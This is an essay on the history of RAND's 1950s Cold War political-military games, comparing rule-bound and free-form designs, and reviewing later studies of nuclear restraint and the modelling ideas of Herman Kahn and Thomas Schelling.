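The American team had more freedom than the rest. The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought their governments would really do, while the Americans could follow whatever strategy they judged best, without keeping to any administration's policy or worrying much about opinion at home. This conflicted with the general rule that players must respect the limits on their executive, but the purpose was to test an American strategy against realistic reactions from the other governments.

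Helmer had described his own test in almost the same words, but the two divisions differed over how to get realistic reactions. Helmer relied on the game's artificial setting to draw them out of the players, while the social scientists relied on specialists who had spent years studying the country they played. As a result, poor rules would spoil Helmer's forecast, and the free-form game could go wrong if its specialists shared a mistaken view of Moscow.

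One rule partly answers the complaint that nobody can repeat a free-form game. After a move had played out, the referee could take everyone back to that moment and restart with a different move or different immediate consequences. This let the players explore more than one branch of the same crisis, though it was not a true repetition because they remembered the first attempt. Emery does not report whether the referees ever used the rule.

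### The four rounds

The social scientists played their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956.

| Round | When | Length | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 1955 | A few days | Eight people from RAND |
| 2 | Early 1955 | A few days | RAND staff |
| 3 | Summer 1955 | Four weeks | A dozen RAND staff, for about half their time |
| 4 | April 1956 | The month | Thirteen people, for nearly all their time, including three senior Foreign Service officers |

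The first two rounds were mainly for working out the design. They also showed that current events, such as a presidential statement or a Soviet announcement, could upset a team's plans halfway through, so later rounds were set in the near future.

According to Bessner, State Department officials were calling Speier by the middle of the first round to ask whether their analysts could join. In the fourth round, one State Department officer joined Goldsen and Hunt on the American team. Another, Edward Page, played the Soviet Union with Raymond Garthoff and Robert Tucker of the Social Science Division. Harvey DeWeerd, Nathan Leites and Kecskemeti played Western Europe. Speier and Marshall refereed with Albert Franklin, a dean at the State Department's Foreign Service Institute. Teams could take technical questions to a panel of seven consultants, who were mostly economists and social scientists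 but included the physicist Herman Kahn.

The four rounds were not independent trials. Six of the eight people in the first round also took part in the fourth, and the division that designed the game provided most of the players and two of the three referees. The State Department's officers, the main outsiders, took part only in the last round.

In an interview late in life, Speier described how the game taught players to think. A player first thinks of a move, then asks how the opponents could answer it and how to respond to each answer, until "finally you stop and do something". Most of this is ordinary game theory, except that Speier's player has to stop before the analysis is complete.

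### A peaceful Soviet line

Emery quotes one sequence from Goldsen's assessment of the fourth round, dated 30 May 1956. The Soviet team kept modernising its forces but adopted a "peaceful" foreign policy. It pressed its case on economic, cultural and political fronts and avoided "sensationally aggressive moves".

NATO was left with nothing dramatic to resist, and the American and European players began to question the whole strategic concept for a war in Europe. They worried about how hard it would be to defend Europe against Soviet missiles, and they grew more aware of how many people an atomic war there would kill. The NATO countries did not want to spend heavily on defence until they were convinced that the new weapons and tactics would make sense.

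France made matters worse because its governments kept changing and its commitments were unstable. This frustrated the American team much as it frustrated real American officials. Goldsen thought the game had reproduced the alliance's tensions "almost all too well".

The arguments led the NATO players to work out the conditions under which the United States might offer to share nuclear weapons, and the aircraft or missiles to deliver them, and under which the European members might accept. Those involved thought this was one of the most useful results of the game, but nobody could tell from one round how likely those conditions were.

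Nobody attacked anyone in this sequence. The most important change was in how much the European governments thought their own defence plans were worth. The mathematicians' game had rules for making alliances, but it is hard to see how its fixed tables could have represented this change.

The outcome also matched what Speier, one of the referees, already believed. In notes for a government panel in June 1955, he had argued that Soviet leaders talked of easing tensions to gain an advantage in the struggle for power. Ten months later, a peaceful Soviet line weakened NATO in the game. The teams made their own moves, and Speier may well have been right about Soviet policy, but the game can't count as independent support for his view.

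No player in any of the four rounds used a nuclear weapon. Players reported that the game was hard work. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND colleague, wrote in 1958 that people who had called for bolder policies outside the game usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. Some found the responsibility exhausting. Goldhamer and Speier thought one of the game's main benefits was that players felt the pressure and uncertainty under which governments decide. All three had reasons to think well of the game, but Davison described how players behaved as well as whether they liked it.

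### What each side thought of the other's game

Helmer wrote to Williams that the mathematicians' game had "vociferous" critics in the Social Science Division, which had taken no part in preparing it. They rejected the game's political model as unrealistic. The only political scientist among the players complained that the game "did not allow for any real political action". Helmer admitted that this would be devastating if true.

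Helmer replied that if international politics is a struggle for power, as the critic defined it, the game contained plenty of it. Players had negotiated alliances, threatened and bribed one another, plotted, stirred up subversion and gone to war. He thought the general charge of unrealism was "somewhat beside the point", since the game had never been meant or claimed to be realistic in detail.

Helmer's defence of leaving out detail works for a game meant to explore how several powers interact, but not for the test of strategy he had described in his speech. A model that included everything would be no easier to understand than the world, and leaving out the price of wheat in one country need not spoil a study of alliances. But the social scientists objected to the political model as a whole, and a test of strategy needs that model to be right in the ways that matter. If a strategy did badly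 only because the game's table of losses was wrong, the result would not show whether the strategy was good.

He put more weight on the modest claim. He told Williams that the game had raised his hopes that a game with several players could be the basic structure for a model of international politics, and that hardly anyone had criticised that structure. The game was educational, but it gave no definite scientific results about how governments would act in the Cold War.

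Mood had already suggested in 1954 that fast computers could make many minor decisions for the players, so that a game could include many more factors without becoming harder to play. This would help with a game that left too much out, but somebody would still have to decide how each new factor worked. Kecskemeti had made the general point in a 1952 article, before either game existed, that social scientists' basic data always involve interpretation, and so judgement, however precisely they measure things. The 30 percent in the table of losses was also a judgement, although the players could not question it during play.

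The mathematicians' case against the free-form game is harder to reconstruct. In January 1955, a month before the social scientists' first round, Helmer objected to experts using their intuition during play. He was objecting to that kind of game in general, since he had not yet seen this one. The objection is still serious, because an outsider can't separate the players' judgement from the referees'.

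Helmer and Dalkey also distrusted expert discussion. In 1951 they had run the first study using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times by questionnaire and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's earlier answers, without meeting. In their published account, they explained that people who argue face to face tend to defend positions they have already taken or give way to a persuasive speaker. They were writing about ordinary expert panels, but the point applies equally to free-form games, whose players argued for weeks and could appeal to referees who were often their own colleagues.

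Dayé (2014), in the German article *In fremden Territorien*, traces the difference between Delphi and political gaming to what each method assumes about knowledge. Delphi treats experts as holders of universal knowledge, which an analyst can pool regardless of who the experts are, while political gaming treats knowledge as shaped by culture. This fits the social scientists' preference for having Soviet specialists play the Soviet Union, since they did not think Soviet leaders would see a crisis as an American would.

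The social scientists saw a weakness in their own game. Goldsen recognised that governments measure gains and losses on different scales and over different lengths of time. He suggested, for example, that Americans were impatient for results while the Soviet leaders would accept heavy sacrifices for a few chosen aims. A victory may also prove ruinous, or an apparent defeat beneficial. He called it "a formidable problem indeed" to allow for all this when judging events in a game, and thought that it ruled out any precise or formal solution. The game had no winner, and each play ended with the participants discussing and evaluating one another's strategies. The social scientists left open how to measure gains and losses, though Dalkey later used a formula to deal with a similar difficulty.

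Neither game lasted long at RAND in its original form. The mathematicians' work led towards games in which people played alongside computers. RAND's analysts eventually decided that the free-form game, which had just occupied thirteen people for a month, took too much time from their other work. But some of the State Department's players thought it was a useful way to teach, and by 1958 the department was looking into using it for training at the Foreign Service Institute.

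By then the game had also reached universities, including MIT, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield ran his own versions. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) said that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games when they presumably had more serious things to do, but that the games had aroused "rather intense interest in respectable quarters".

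## Why one game went nuclear and the other did not

In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, John Emery argues that the social scientists' game stayed peaceful because it was realistic enough for the players to feel responsible for what they did. The mathematicians' game represented a hydrogen bomb as a row of percentages, which he thinks made it easy to drop one.

### Realism, emotion and restraint

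Emery's argument rests on ideas from Aristotle and David Hume. Aristotle held that acting well takes practical judgement, the ability to see what is right in particular circumstances without deducing it from a rule. Hume held that we care about others because we feel something of their pain ourselves. Emery argues that a realistic game, unlike an abstract one, gives its players particular circumstances to judge and people to feel for.

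Emery found no explicit moral argument in the surviving papers of either game. To explain this, he cites Carol Cohn, who studied American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and found that they regarded humanitarian concerns as emotional and inexpert. He thinks the players in the social scientists' game had moral scruples and acted on them without voicing them.

His main source is W. Phillips Davison, the RAND colleague who noticed that advocates of bold policies became cautious once they had to play a government. Davison explained in 1958 that players "quickly gained a sense of the awful consequences" a bad move might have, and with it a sense of "crushing responsibility". He added that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. At the end of a later game at MIT, a graduate student who was a staunch Democrat and had played the United States admitted sympathising for the first time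 with John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State.

This is good evidence that the players felt responsible and became careful. But Davison was describing only the free-form game, and nobody seems to have asked the mathematicians' players how they felt. The recordings might have shown their mood, but RAND no longer had a machine to play them. Emery writes that it is "not certain why" these players were so ready to strike. He suggests the game's abstraction as one possible reason, but also that they may not have taken the game seriously or may have been deliberately testing its limits.

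He also argues by elimination that if the players had cared only about their own side's survival, both games should have shown restraint, so the difference must come from something other than self-interest. This argument holds only if restraint served the players equally well in both games. The mathematicians' table of losses seems to have favoured whoever struck first, so a player who cared only about winning had reason both to strike and to fear being struck. In the free-form game, nobody could look up what an attack would achieve. Self-interest alone could therefore have produced war in one game and peace in the other.

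### What else differed

The two games differed in many ways besides how vividly they presented a nuclear war.

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Individuals, only one of them a political scientist | Mostly political specialists, joined by State Department officers in the last round |
| Task | Run a group of countries and compete for power | Act as a particular government would, with more freedom for the Americans |
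| Purpose | Develop a device for testing strategies | Work out political questions by arguing about them |
| Information | Boards open to view | Secret written moves |
| Pace | A full game in two weeks | Up to a month, with long discussions |
| Effects of a hydrogen bomb | Fixed percentages | Whatever the referees judged |
| Limits on an attack | Only the printed rules | A referee could refuse the move |

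Emery would count several of these features as part of what made the social scientists' game realistic. But he claims that realism worked by engaging the players' emotions, and some of these features could have prevented a nuclear war without doing that.

The clearest example is the instruction that players imitate their governments. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so a Soviet or European team that followed this instruction would be unlikely to use one except in an extreme crisis. Emery reports no case of a referee rejecting a nuclear strike, but the referees' power to do so could have discouraged players from proposing one.

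The situations the players faced may matter as much. The peaceful Soviet policy in the last round of the free-form game hardly tested nuclear restraint, since nobody was losing a war. The mathematicians' final round ended when atomic war broke out, so its players never had to govern what was left.

The effect of secrecy is harder to guess, since uncertainty about an opponent's plans can make a player careful or afraid of a surprise attack. The difference in purpose may explain less than it seems to, because the mathematicians' early games and the social scientists' first two rounds were both trials. People trying out a new game might well start an atomic war to see whether the rules for it work, but nobody started a nuclear war in those two rounds.

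### Restraint in 26 later games

The social scientists' method spread to MIT and the Pentagon, where the players included senior officials. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972. These records are unusually useful to historians because they include the players' discussions of their decisions afterwards. The players used nuclear weapons in only two games. In both, American troops were facing serious defeat, and the participants regretted it.

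Pauly sorted the reasons that players gave for holding back into five kinds. In Ludvik (2019), *Article Review 120*, a review of the study, the political scientist Jan Ludvik gives the counts:

| Reason | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy would retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality: nuclear weapons would not help militarily | 9 |
| Reputation: others would condemn the user | 8 |
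| Ethics: using them would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent: using them would weaken the tradition of non-use | 1 |

Players gave deterrence as their only reason in five games and practicality in one. They never gave any other reason alone, so the records do not establish whether reputation or ethics would have been enough to restrain them.

Ludvik doubted about a quarter of Pauly's classifications. He also wanted to know more about the scenarios, since players' restraint is surprising only if they had some temptation to use nuclear weapons. The first game in the set, for instance, concerned a "Poland crisis". If this resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO's forces did not intervene, it is not surprising that nobody used a nuclear weapon. Another game, DETEX, is more informative. Its designers made small tactical weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the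 players still could not see how using them would deter further attack.

Emery treats Pauly's results as support. They show that players usually exercised restraint in free-form games well beyond RAND, but the reasons players gave are mostly not the ones Emery's theory would suggest. Emery replies that players used the language their profession respected and kept their moral doubts private. This may be true, but it means that the transcripts fit his explanation whether or not anyone mentions morality. Davison's testimony is also ambiguous, because a player appalled by the "awful consequences" of a mistake could be thinking of foreign civilians or of retaliation.

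Players found such games absorbing. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965), produced by MIT's Center for International Studies, covered the 148 senior participants in the center's nine games. Of the 82 who replied, almost two-thirds described their involvement as extreme or intense. The survey also suggests another reason players were cautious. What they took from a game depended largely on the knowledge and concerns they brought to it, and those who found a scenario's assumptions unfamiliar tended to fall back on their own picture of the present. In the 1950s and 1960s, that was a world in which governments threatened nuclear war but did not fight one.

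Some of the contrast between RAND's two games could also come from the players rather than the rules, because they had different kinds of players. Pauly found that senior officials and strategists were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s.

### Three RAND games that escalated

Free-form play did not always calm the players down. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three RAND crisis games set in Europe in the late 1960s, then a few years in the future. A Blue team played the United States, a Red team played the Soviet Union, and referees played everyone else. In two of the games, Red seized territory or tried to change the legal status of Berlin, and in the third it exploited a quarrel between two smaller countries. The teams could escalate as far as general nuclear war.

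The games had much in common with the social scientists' earlier one. Harvey DeWeerd, who had played Western Europe in 1956, wrote two of the scenarios. Olaf Helmer, who had helped build the mathematicians' game, took part. Play lasted from two afternoons in the first game to two weeks in the third.

Escalation divided the Blue team more than any other subject. Some players wanted to add as little force as possible at each step, to signal Blue's intentions and leave Red room to back down. Others objected that small steps were predictable and that Red, with its local military advantage, could match each one. They preferred large jumps that Red could not predict. Blue settled on small steps at first and large ones later. When Red matched each small step, Blue concluded that more of them would achieve nothing. It then jumped to a much higher level of violence without testing Red's intentions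 again. The violence was soon out of proportion to the minor political gains Red had wanted.

Averch and Lavin compared the Red teams' behavior with real crises and knew of no case in which the Soviet Union had persisted as far. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Soviet Union might have put pressure on Berlin if it had been matching every American move, but it did not. They thought that real escalation might well be much slower. They were less sure that it would stop at a lower level, because both superpowers had vital interests and prestige at stake in Europe.

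They traced much of the speed to the design of the games. Red and Blue could communicate only by formal notes and "hot-line" messages, which the referees screened. Ambassadors could not talk privately, and neither side could use an informal go-between whom it might later disown. Because teams had so few ways to find out what the other side wanted, they tended to see a diplomatic note as weakness unless a military move backed it, and a team that waited often lost its best options.

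The referees also prolonged the crisis in the third game. After they told Red that an important smaller country was wavering in its loyalties, Red indicated that it would yield to Blue's terms. The referees then changed that country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. An outsider who saw only how far the violence rose would have mistaken the organisers' decision for evidence of how governments behave.

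The 1964 report concentrates on method and does not state whether any team used a nuclear weapon. A follow-up, *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1965), describes how hard it was for the political players to direct the military ones in rapidly escalating nuclear crises.

These games are evidence against a simple rule that expert players and free-form play produce restraint. Emery could still defend his theory by saying that two afternoons were too short for players to feel much. But the two-week game escalated too, and Averch and Lavin thought it obvious that no game could reproduce the emotions of a real crisis. In 1983 a more senior player, the US Secretary of Defense, took part in a classified war game. It escalated to nuclear war much faster than the participants expected, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024),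 a blog post about a New York Times article on the game.

### Restraint in a game and restraint in office

If players hold back because they have felt what a nuclear war would mean, they might carry that feeling into government. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in crisis games directed by Thomas Schelling, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed how realistic the games were. Ludvik repeats the remark in support of Pauly's use of such evidence. The remark shows that the games seemed realistic to someone who then lived through a crisis, although McNaughton would not have been the one to order a nuclear strike.

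Players may also have wanted to look responsible. In the free-form game they answered to referees and fellow players who were often their colleagues. A diplomat who destroyed Moscow would have had to explain it to the other diplomats and then go back to work with them. In the mathematicians' game, an attack could simply be a clever move. This would account for the change Davison saw, because a writer who calls for bold policies in an article seldom has to defend them to a room of specialists soon afterward.

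The designers' account partly supports this explanation. Goldhamer and Speier wrote that the pressure their players felt partly reflected the earnestness and sense of responsibility with which they played. On this account, the players brought with them some of the responsibility that Emery credits to the game. Pauly's evidence cannot settle the matter. The reputational worries he found included the opinion of peers as well as of allies and the world, and one cannot tell from a transcript whether a player who mentions foreign opinion is also thinking of the other players.

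Holding office brings pressures that a game lacks, and these could make leaders either more or less likely than players to use nuclear weapons. A president whose army is being destroyed may be readier to use them than someone playing a president, and the two games in which Pauly's players did so suggest that caution fails when a side is being defeated. But Averch and Lavin pointed out that decisions in a game meet almost none of the resistance and delay that even a president's orders can meet in government, which could make players more dangerous than real leaders. Emery acknowledges that the social scientists' game also left out nuclear accidents and launches caused by misperception, which restrained leaders can only partly prevent.

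### Separating realism from the rest

An experiment could test Emery's explanation. Researchers would randomly assign players to two versions of the same crisis game, one that showed the damage from a nuclear strike as percentages and one that described the same damage in reports from named cities and hospitals. The rules, the time allowed, the referees' powers and the military advantage of striking first would stay the same. If Emery is right, players should strike less often in the version with reports, and those who say they felt the strongest emotions should be the most reluctant to strike.

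Other versions would keep the description of a strike the same and change one of the rival causes. If the table of losses drove the mathematicians' players to war, removing the advantage of striking first should reduce attacks. To test the effect of wanting to look responsible, researchers could let some players move anonymously and tell the others that they would have to defend their moves to colleagues.

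Varying one feature of a game at a time is an old idea. Goldhamer and Speier listed variants of their game that any thorough study should try, and *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND crisis game designed so that researchers could change important variables and rerun it.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, came closer to a full experiment. They analysed 425 plays of SIGNAL, an online game for three players with fixed rules and no referees. The countries are fictional, and players score points for building infrastructure, gathering resources and not losing territory. Two of the three players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games these were all high-yield, and in the other 216 the two players also had low-yield weapons and weapons designed to knock out electronics.

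The published regression implies that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of the games with only high-yield weapons. Without the last round, when a player could strike without fear of reprisal, the figure is about 61 percent. Both rates are far higher than the two games in 26 that Pauly found, which fits the idea that players of abstract, rule-bound games use nuclear weapons readily. But SIGNAL's players included paid online volunteers, and the game rewarded points, so the comparison mixes several possible causes, as the one at RAND does. Games that included more players with national-security experience were not clearly more or less likely to involve nuclear use. This seems to conflict with Pauly's finding about officials and students, although a job in national security is not the same as a senior post in government.

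Reddie and Goldblum also put similar situations to people in a survey. Respondents were significantly more likely to recommend a nuclear strike when both sides had the additional types of weapon. In the game, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. Reddie and Goldblum compared the two methods but did not vary how realistic the game was.

None of these studies varied realism while keeping everything else fixed. The tools for doing so have improved since the 1950s. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why governments have not used nuclear weapons, mentions researchers who now place people in crisis scenarios in virtual reality. Researchers could use this equipment to present the same decision under the same rules with either a table of percentages or a view of a city.

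## Herman Kahn's use of models and games

Herman Kahn belonged to neither side in the dispute over the Cold War games. He was a physicist known for his calculations, but in April 1956 he joined the panel that answered players' technical questions in the last round of the social scientists' free-form game. In 1957, he and Irwin Mann circulated drafts of a planned book, *Military Planning in an Uncertain World*. They credited Andrew Marshall, a referee of the free-form game, with introducing them to many of their ideas, and thanked Olaf Helmer, who had helped build the rival game, for his comments.

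The book was to cover game theory and war gaming in neighbouring chapters, as two techniques among several. A later chapter, "Ten Common Pitfalls", covered analysts' mistakes, including overambition, which meant failing to limit a study properly. Kahn and Mann first wrote it as a diatribe, then softened it. A colleague answered with a satire, "Nine Helpful Hints", which they liked so much that they planned to print it too.

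### Insight rather than numbers

Kahn and Mann hoped that studying solved games would train an analyst's judgement for cases that no theorem covers, and that seeing the limits of mathematics would curb analysts' ambitions. They liked game theory's vocabulary because its terms have exact meanings, and they complained that social scientists felt no obligation to use one another's terms.

One of their examples is a duel among three people. A hits the target half the time, B a third of the time and C a quarter of the time. They draw lots for the order and take turns shooting until one is left. A and B aim at each other, because each is the other's most dangerous opponent. C fires into the air, because if C killed one of them, the other would shoot at C next. C does better to wait and take the first shot at the survivor.

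If A shoots before B, A wins their duel three times in four. C then faces the winner, and beats A two times in five or B half the time. C's chance is therefore 3/4 × 2/5 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 42.5 percent. If B shoots before A, C's chance is 45 percent. Averaged over the two orders, C, the worst shot, has the best chance of surviving, at about 44 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for A and 19 percent for B.

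The percentages are useless outside the example, but the reasoning also fits the mathematicians' early Cold War game in which a third player took over both superpowers.

A and B could agree to shoot at C first, but C would then shoot at A, the better shot of the two. B would gain more from the pact than A, so A could reasonably ask for something in return. Kahn and Mann used a formula by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley to work out one fair division of the chances, but conceded that none of the available solutions was completely satisfying.

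They saw the same limit in real bargaining. A friend of theirs, whom they call Alex, bought leftover coats every year from two partners in New York. Each time, the three men argued for four or five hours, with much mutual admiration and many threats, and settled on $10 to $12 a coat. One year Alex was in a hurry, and one of the two authors suggested that he walk in and offer $12. Alex replied that this might cut the bargaining to half an hour, but the price would end up nearer $20 and set a bad precedent. He bought nothing that year. In theory, a quick sale at $12 would have suited everyone, and only someone who knew the ritual could have predicted that Alex wouldn't buy.

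*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* says the mathematicians' Cold War Game failed because it could not turn human behaviour into accurate numbers for game theory's tables. Kahn and Mann had not expected the theory to produce such numbers.

### Modelism

Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, used the word "modelism" for pushing a model beyond the questions it suits. The text began as an afternoon's lecture and workshop meant to make Air Force audiences more critical readers of systems analyses. It designs a bomber force in a "toy" example with invented numbers. Planes and bombs cost $5 million each. The enemy keeps its aircraft on two airfields, and a raid must get past a wide area defence and then the local defences around each field.

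RAND's fuller studies followed such a raid on a map through detection, tracking and interception, and could take months. Kahn and Mann instead represented the area defence with a single curve relating each plane's chance of getting through to the number of planes attacking. The chance is about 36 percent when eight planes attack and about 60 percent when sixteen attack, because more planes overload the defenders. They warned that one curve holds only for a narrow range of conditions.

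Kahn and Mann then tried a tactic in which the planes that survive the area defences regroup before attacking the airfields. Suppose twelve planes fly in two groups, one for each airfield, and each group has four bombers and two escorts that carry no bombs. The curve gives each plane a 51 percent chance of passing the area defences. The chance that at least one group loses all its bombers, and so cannot bomb its airfield, is then about 11 percent. Regrouping the survivors looks better. Kahn and Mann calculated the improvement and showed that it appears once the budget is large enough.

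They then confessed to a "sin" in their calculation, which had treated the area defences as a thin barrier with empty space behind it where planes could regroup safely. Real area defences are deep and leave no neutral zone before the local ones, so planes that waited for others would fly roundabout routes under fire, and more of them would be lost. The simplification did no harm when the question was how to divide money between planes and bombs, but it was misleading when the question was whether to regroup in flight, because it left out the losses from regrouping. They also admitted to exaggerating the improvement on their chart because the real one was too small to see.

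Their remedy was to set the hidden costs of the analyst's preferred option obviously too high, and to recommend it only if it still came out ahead. RAND's two-page paper *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stressed that the question matters, not the model.

### An opponent who reacts

The lecture next gives the enemy more and more freedom. The defender has $150 million to spend on area defences, local defences and shelters for its planes, and does not know whether the attack will be small, medium or large. A defence designed for the small attack would save only 15.8 percent of the planes from the large one, while the best design for the large attack would save 26.4 percent. Kahn and Mann looked for a compromise that would do nearly as well against each attack as the best design for it. They put $30 million into area defences, $30 million into local defences and $90 million into shelters.

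| Planes that survive | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best defence for that attack | 69.5% | 39.9% | 26.4% |
| Compromise defence | 66.2% | 38.2% | 23.6% |
| Compromise defence against a new missile | 48% | 23% | 16% |

The last row shows what happens when the enemy does something the model left out. Kahn and Mann gave the enemy a missile that its planes could launch from beyond the range of the local defences, which made the money spent on those defences worthless. They expected readers to complain that this broke the rules, and replied that ignoring an enemy who breaks the rules can be disastrous. Their game theory chapter has a similar example, in which two men exchange gifts and one comes out ahead on average as long as the other can carry only three coconuts. If the other man brings four, the advantage reverses.

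They countered the missile by buying longer-range local defences until the enemy would gain nothing by standing off. They compared this to having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. They then had to stop the calculation because long-range local defences began to look like area defences, and it no longer made sense to model the two as separate barriers.

In the final stage, both sides choose how to divide their money between attack and defence. Blue has $350 million and Red has $250 million. Red strikes first, and Blue hits back with the forces it has left. Even a few options at each step give 32,400 combinations, so Kahn and Mann used the earlier results to fix most of the minor choices.

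If Red must set its budget first and Blue can see it, Red does best to spend about $90 million on attack, and Blue can destroy about 65 percent of Red's force. If Blue must set its budget first and Red can see it, Blue can count on destroying only 50 percent. The forces and weapons are the same in both cases; only the order of the choices and what each side knows differ. Kahn and Mann thought such questions probably mattered much more than the approximations in their model. RAND's two Cold War games differed on this point, since the mathematicians played with open boards and the social scientists with secret moves.

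Kahn and Mann also wanted the analyst to allow the enemy everything that physics, engineering and economics permit, and at first to ignore political restraints. In the free-form game, the social scientists' Soviet team had to act as the Soviet government really would. Kahn and Mann's approach makes sense for someone buying defences that must last ten years, because the enemy's intentions may change in that time, but it is little help in predicting what Moscow would do next week. It also depends on the analyst to think of the enemy's surprises, while in a game another person can think of them.

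### Facts, opinions and intuition

Kahn and Mann sorted conclusions into three kinds. Other people can repeat the steps behind a scientific or technical "fact" and get the same answer. A "considered opinion" depends on the person who holds it, but the reasoning is explicit, so others can check it. The reasoning behind an "intuitive judgment" is hidden, and the judgment is "essentially as good or bad as the man who is making it".

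In their example, a general wants to drop more bombs in the next thirty days. An analyst works out that one tactic would double the bombs on target but triple the planes shot down, while another would triple the bombs and multiply the losses by ten. The analyst's estimate is a considered opinion. The general picks the second tactic because the bombs seem worth losing most of the air force. Since the same figures could have justified the opposite choice, the general's decision is an intuitive judgement, though not necessarily a bad one.

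Under this scheme, a diplomat's refusal to use a nuclear weapon in a game was an intuitive judgement, even if well informed, and so was another player's decision to use one.

Kahn and Mann also compared two forces that they could not choose between by calculation alone. The first could destroy 40 percent of Red's targets whoever struck first. The second could destroy 90 percent if Blue struck first and 40 percent if Red did, so it is at least as good in every row of the table. But it also gives Red more reason to attack first, because Red knows it would be much worse off if Blue did. On the other hand, Red may be more careful about provoking Blue elsewhere, for example by attacking Blue's allies. Kahn and Mann saw a strong case for the second force, but they were unsure how the numbers would come out and treated the choice as a matter of intuition.

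### Scenarios and the escalation ladder

Kahn increasingly used stories for problems like this. The game theory chapter ends with five "games of deterrence" without payoffs or solutions. In the first, two enemies sit in a locked room, each with a button that sets off the same keg of dynamite. Whoever first convinces the other that he is mad enough to press it can demand anything, so each benefits from committing himself to blow them both up if the other goes too far. In the second, each has wired the other's house instead, and striking first gives a huge advantage.

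The third game adds concrete cellars, where a member of each family waits with a button and will probably survive to take revenge. This makes a surprise attack much less attractive, but the threat is not useful for everything, since nobody will believe a man who threatens to blow up his neighbour's house over a barking dog. The fourth game adds neighbours who have no buttons or cellars. A man whose cellar can hold his whole family can more credibly issue an ultimatum on behalf of these neighbours. The last game adds a race to develop better dynamite and concrete.

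In each story, the author changes a condition or two and considers what sensible people would then do. This resembles game theory, except that the author decides how everyone behaves. Kahn used the same method on a larger scale in his scenarios, written accounts of how an imagined crisis might unfold. In 1961 he left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, where his interests widened well beyond weapons. In *Ways To Go Wrong*, Kahn and Wiener list ten pitfalls in social decisions, beginning with criteria that are too narrow.

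His best-known attempt to organize such stories is the ladder in *On Escalation: Metaphors and Scenarios* (1965), which has 44 rungs of increasing severity. The first 20 are non-nuclear, according to *The Coming Storm*, a study of escalation risks in the war in Ukraine by the think tank CSIS. On the top rung, "spasm or insensate war", both sides fire everything they have. Researchers have since used the ladder to describe the moves of language models in simulated crises.

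Kahn's escalation ladder sets out options in advance, and its users consider how each side will reply to the other, as they would in a formal model. It also follows a crisis through both political and military moves, as a free-form game does. But it has no payoffs, so nobody can solve it. It also has no opposing player to try something Kahn had not imagined, and no referee to tell him that a step was implausible.

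The essay *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* objected that Kahn's assumptions could count as data only if they seemed reasonable, and found little reason to think that they did. It described statements in his books, and in Schelling's, as "oracular". Kahn and Mann had made a similar charge against analysts who present intuition as analysis. The order of the ladder's rungs rests mainly on Kahn's intuition, though it looks like a considered opinion because anyone can inspect it.

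The crisis games that Averch and Lavin described raise another doubt about Kahn's escalation ladder, because their Blue team gave up small steps for a jump out of all proportion to what Red wanted. This does not refute Kahn, who allowed for skipped rungs. But a ladder is useful for bargaining only if both sides roughly agree on how far apart its rungs are, and Kahn could not find out whether people agree on that by writing the rungs down.

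Kahn mostly gave the methods separate jobs instead of reconciling them. Calculation was for comparing forces once someone had listed the options, game theory was for clarifying concepts, and scenarios were for events that no model covered. This was sensible, and his warnings about modelism were better than most of what either side said about the other's approach. But the division gave analysts no way to decide which to believe when a calculation and a game produced different answers to the same question. In his escalation ladder, Kahn also gave up the main safeguard of each method, because nobody could check the ladder's steps mathematically and no opposing player could upset them.

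## Thomas Schelling's case for crisis games

Kahn could not tell whether two enemies would agree on how far apart the rungs of his ladder were. Thomas Schelling was mainly interested in questions of this kind. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, in which what one side can get depends heavily on what the other decides to do. Governments can bargain without words, because a government that occupies or evacuates territory is also making a threat or an offer.

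Schelling thought that pure conflict, in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed, would arise almost only in a war of extermination. Enemies who can still avoid a ruinous war, or keep it small, have a common interest in doing so. Similarly, a successful strike by a trade union does not bankrupt the employer, and it may never have to take place. For him, winning meant doing well by one's own values, whether or not the enemy did worse.

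Deterrence, on this view, is the skilful non-use of military force. A threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if the enemy also believes a promise that it will be spared if it complies. A country's great capacity for surprise attack weakens that promise, because a frightened enemy may strike first to avoid being disarmed.

Schelling complained that the people who worked out such ideas had little theory to help them. He wrote that deterrence had no scientific literature comparable to that on inflation, Asiatic flu or smog. Game theory had seemed promising fifteen years earlier, but its best results were about pure conflict, which he considered a special case.

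### Three dollars or two

In Kahn and Mann's version of matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Schelling tried a version in which both players want to match but disagree about where. A and B each say "heads" or "tails" without communicating, and they win these prizes:

| | B says heads | B says tails |
|---|---|---|
| A says heads | A $3, B $2 | Nothing |
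| A says tails | Nothing | A $2, B $3 |

Two heads and two tails are both equilibria, because in either case a player who switched alone would get nothing. The table gives no reason to prefer one to the other, because swapping both the players' names and the names of the sides produces the same table. If each player goes for the $3, A says heads, B says tails, and both get nothing.

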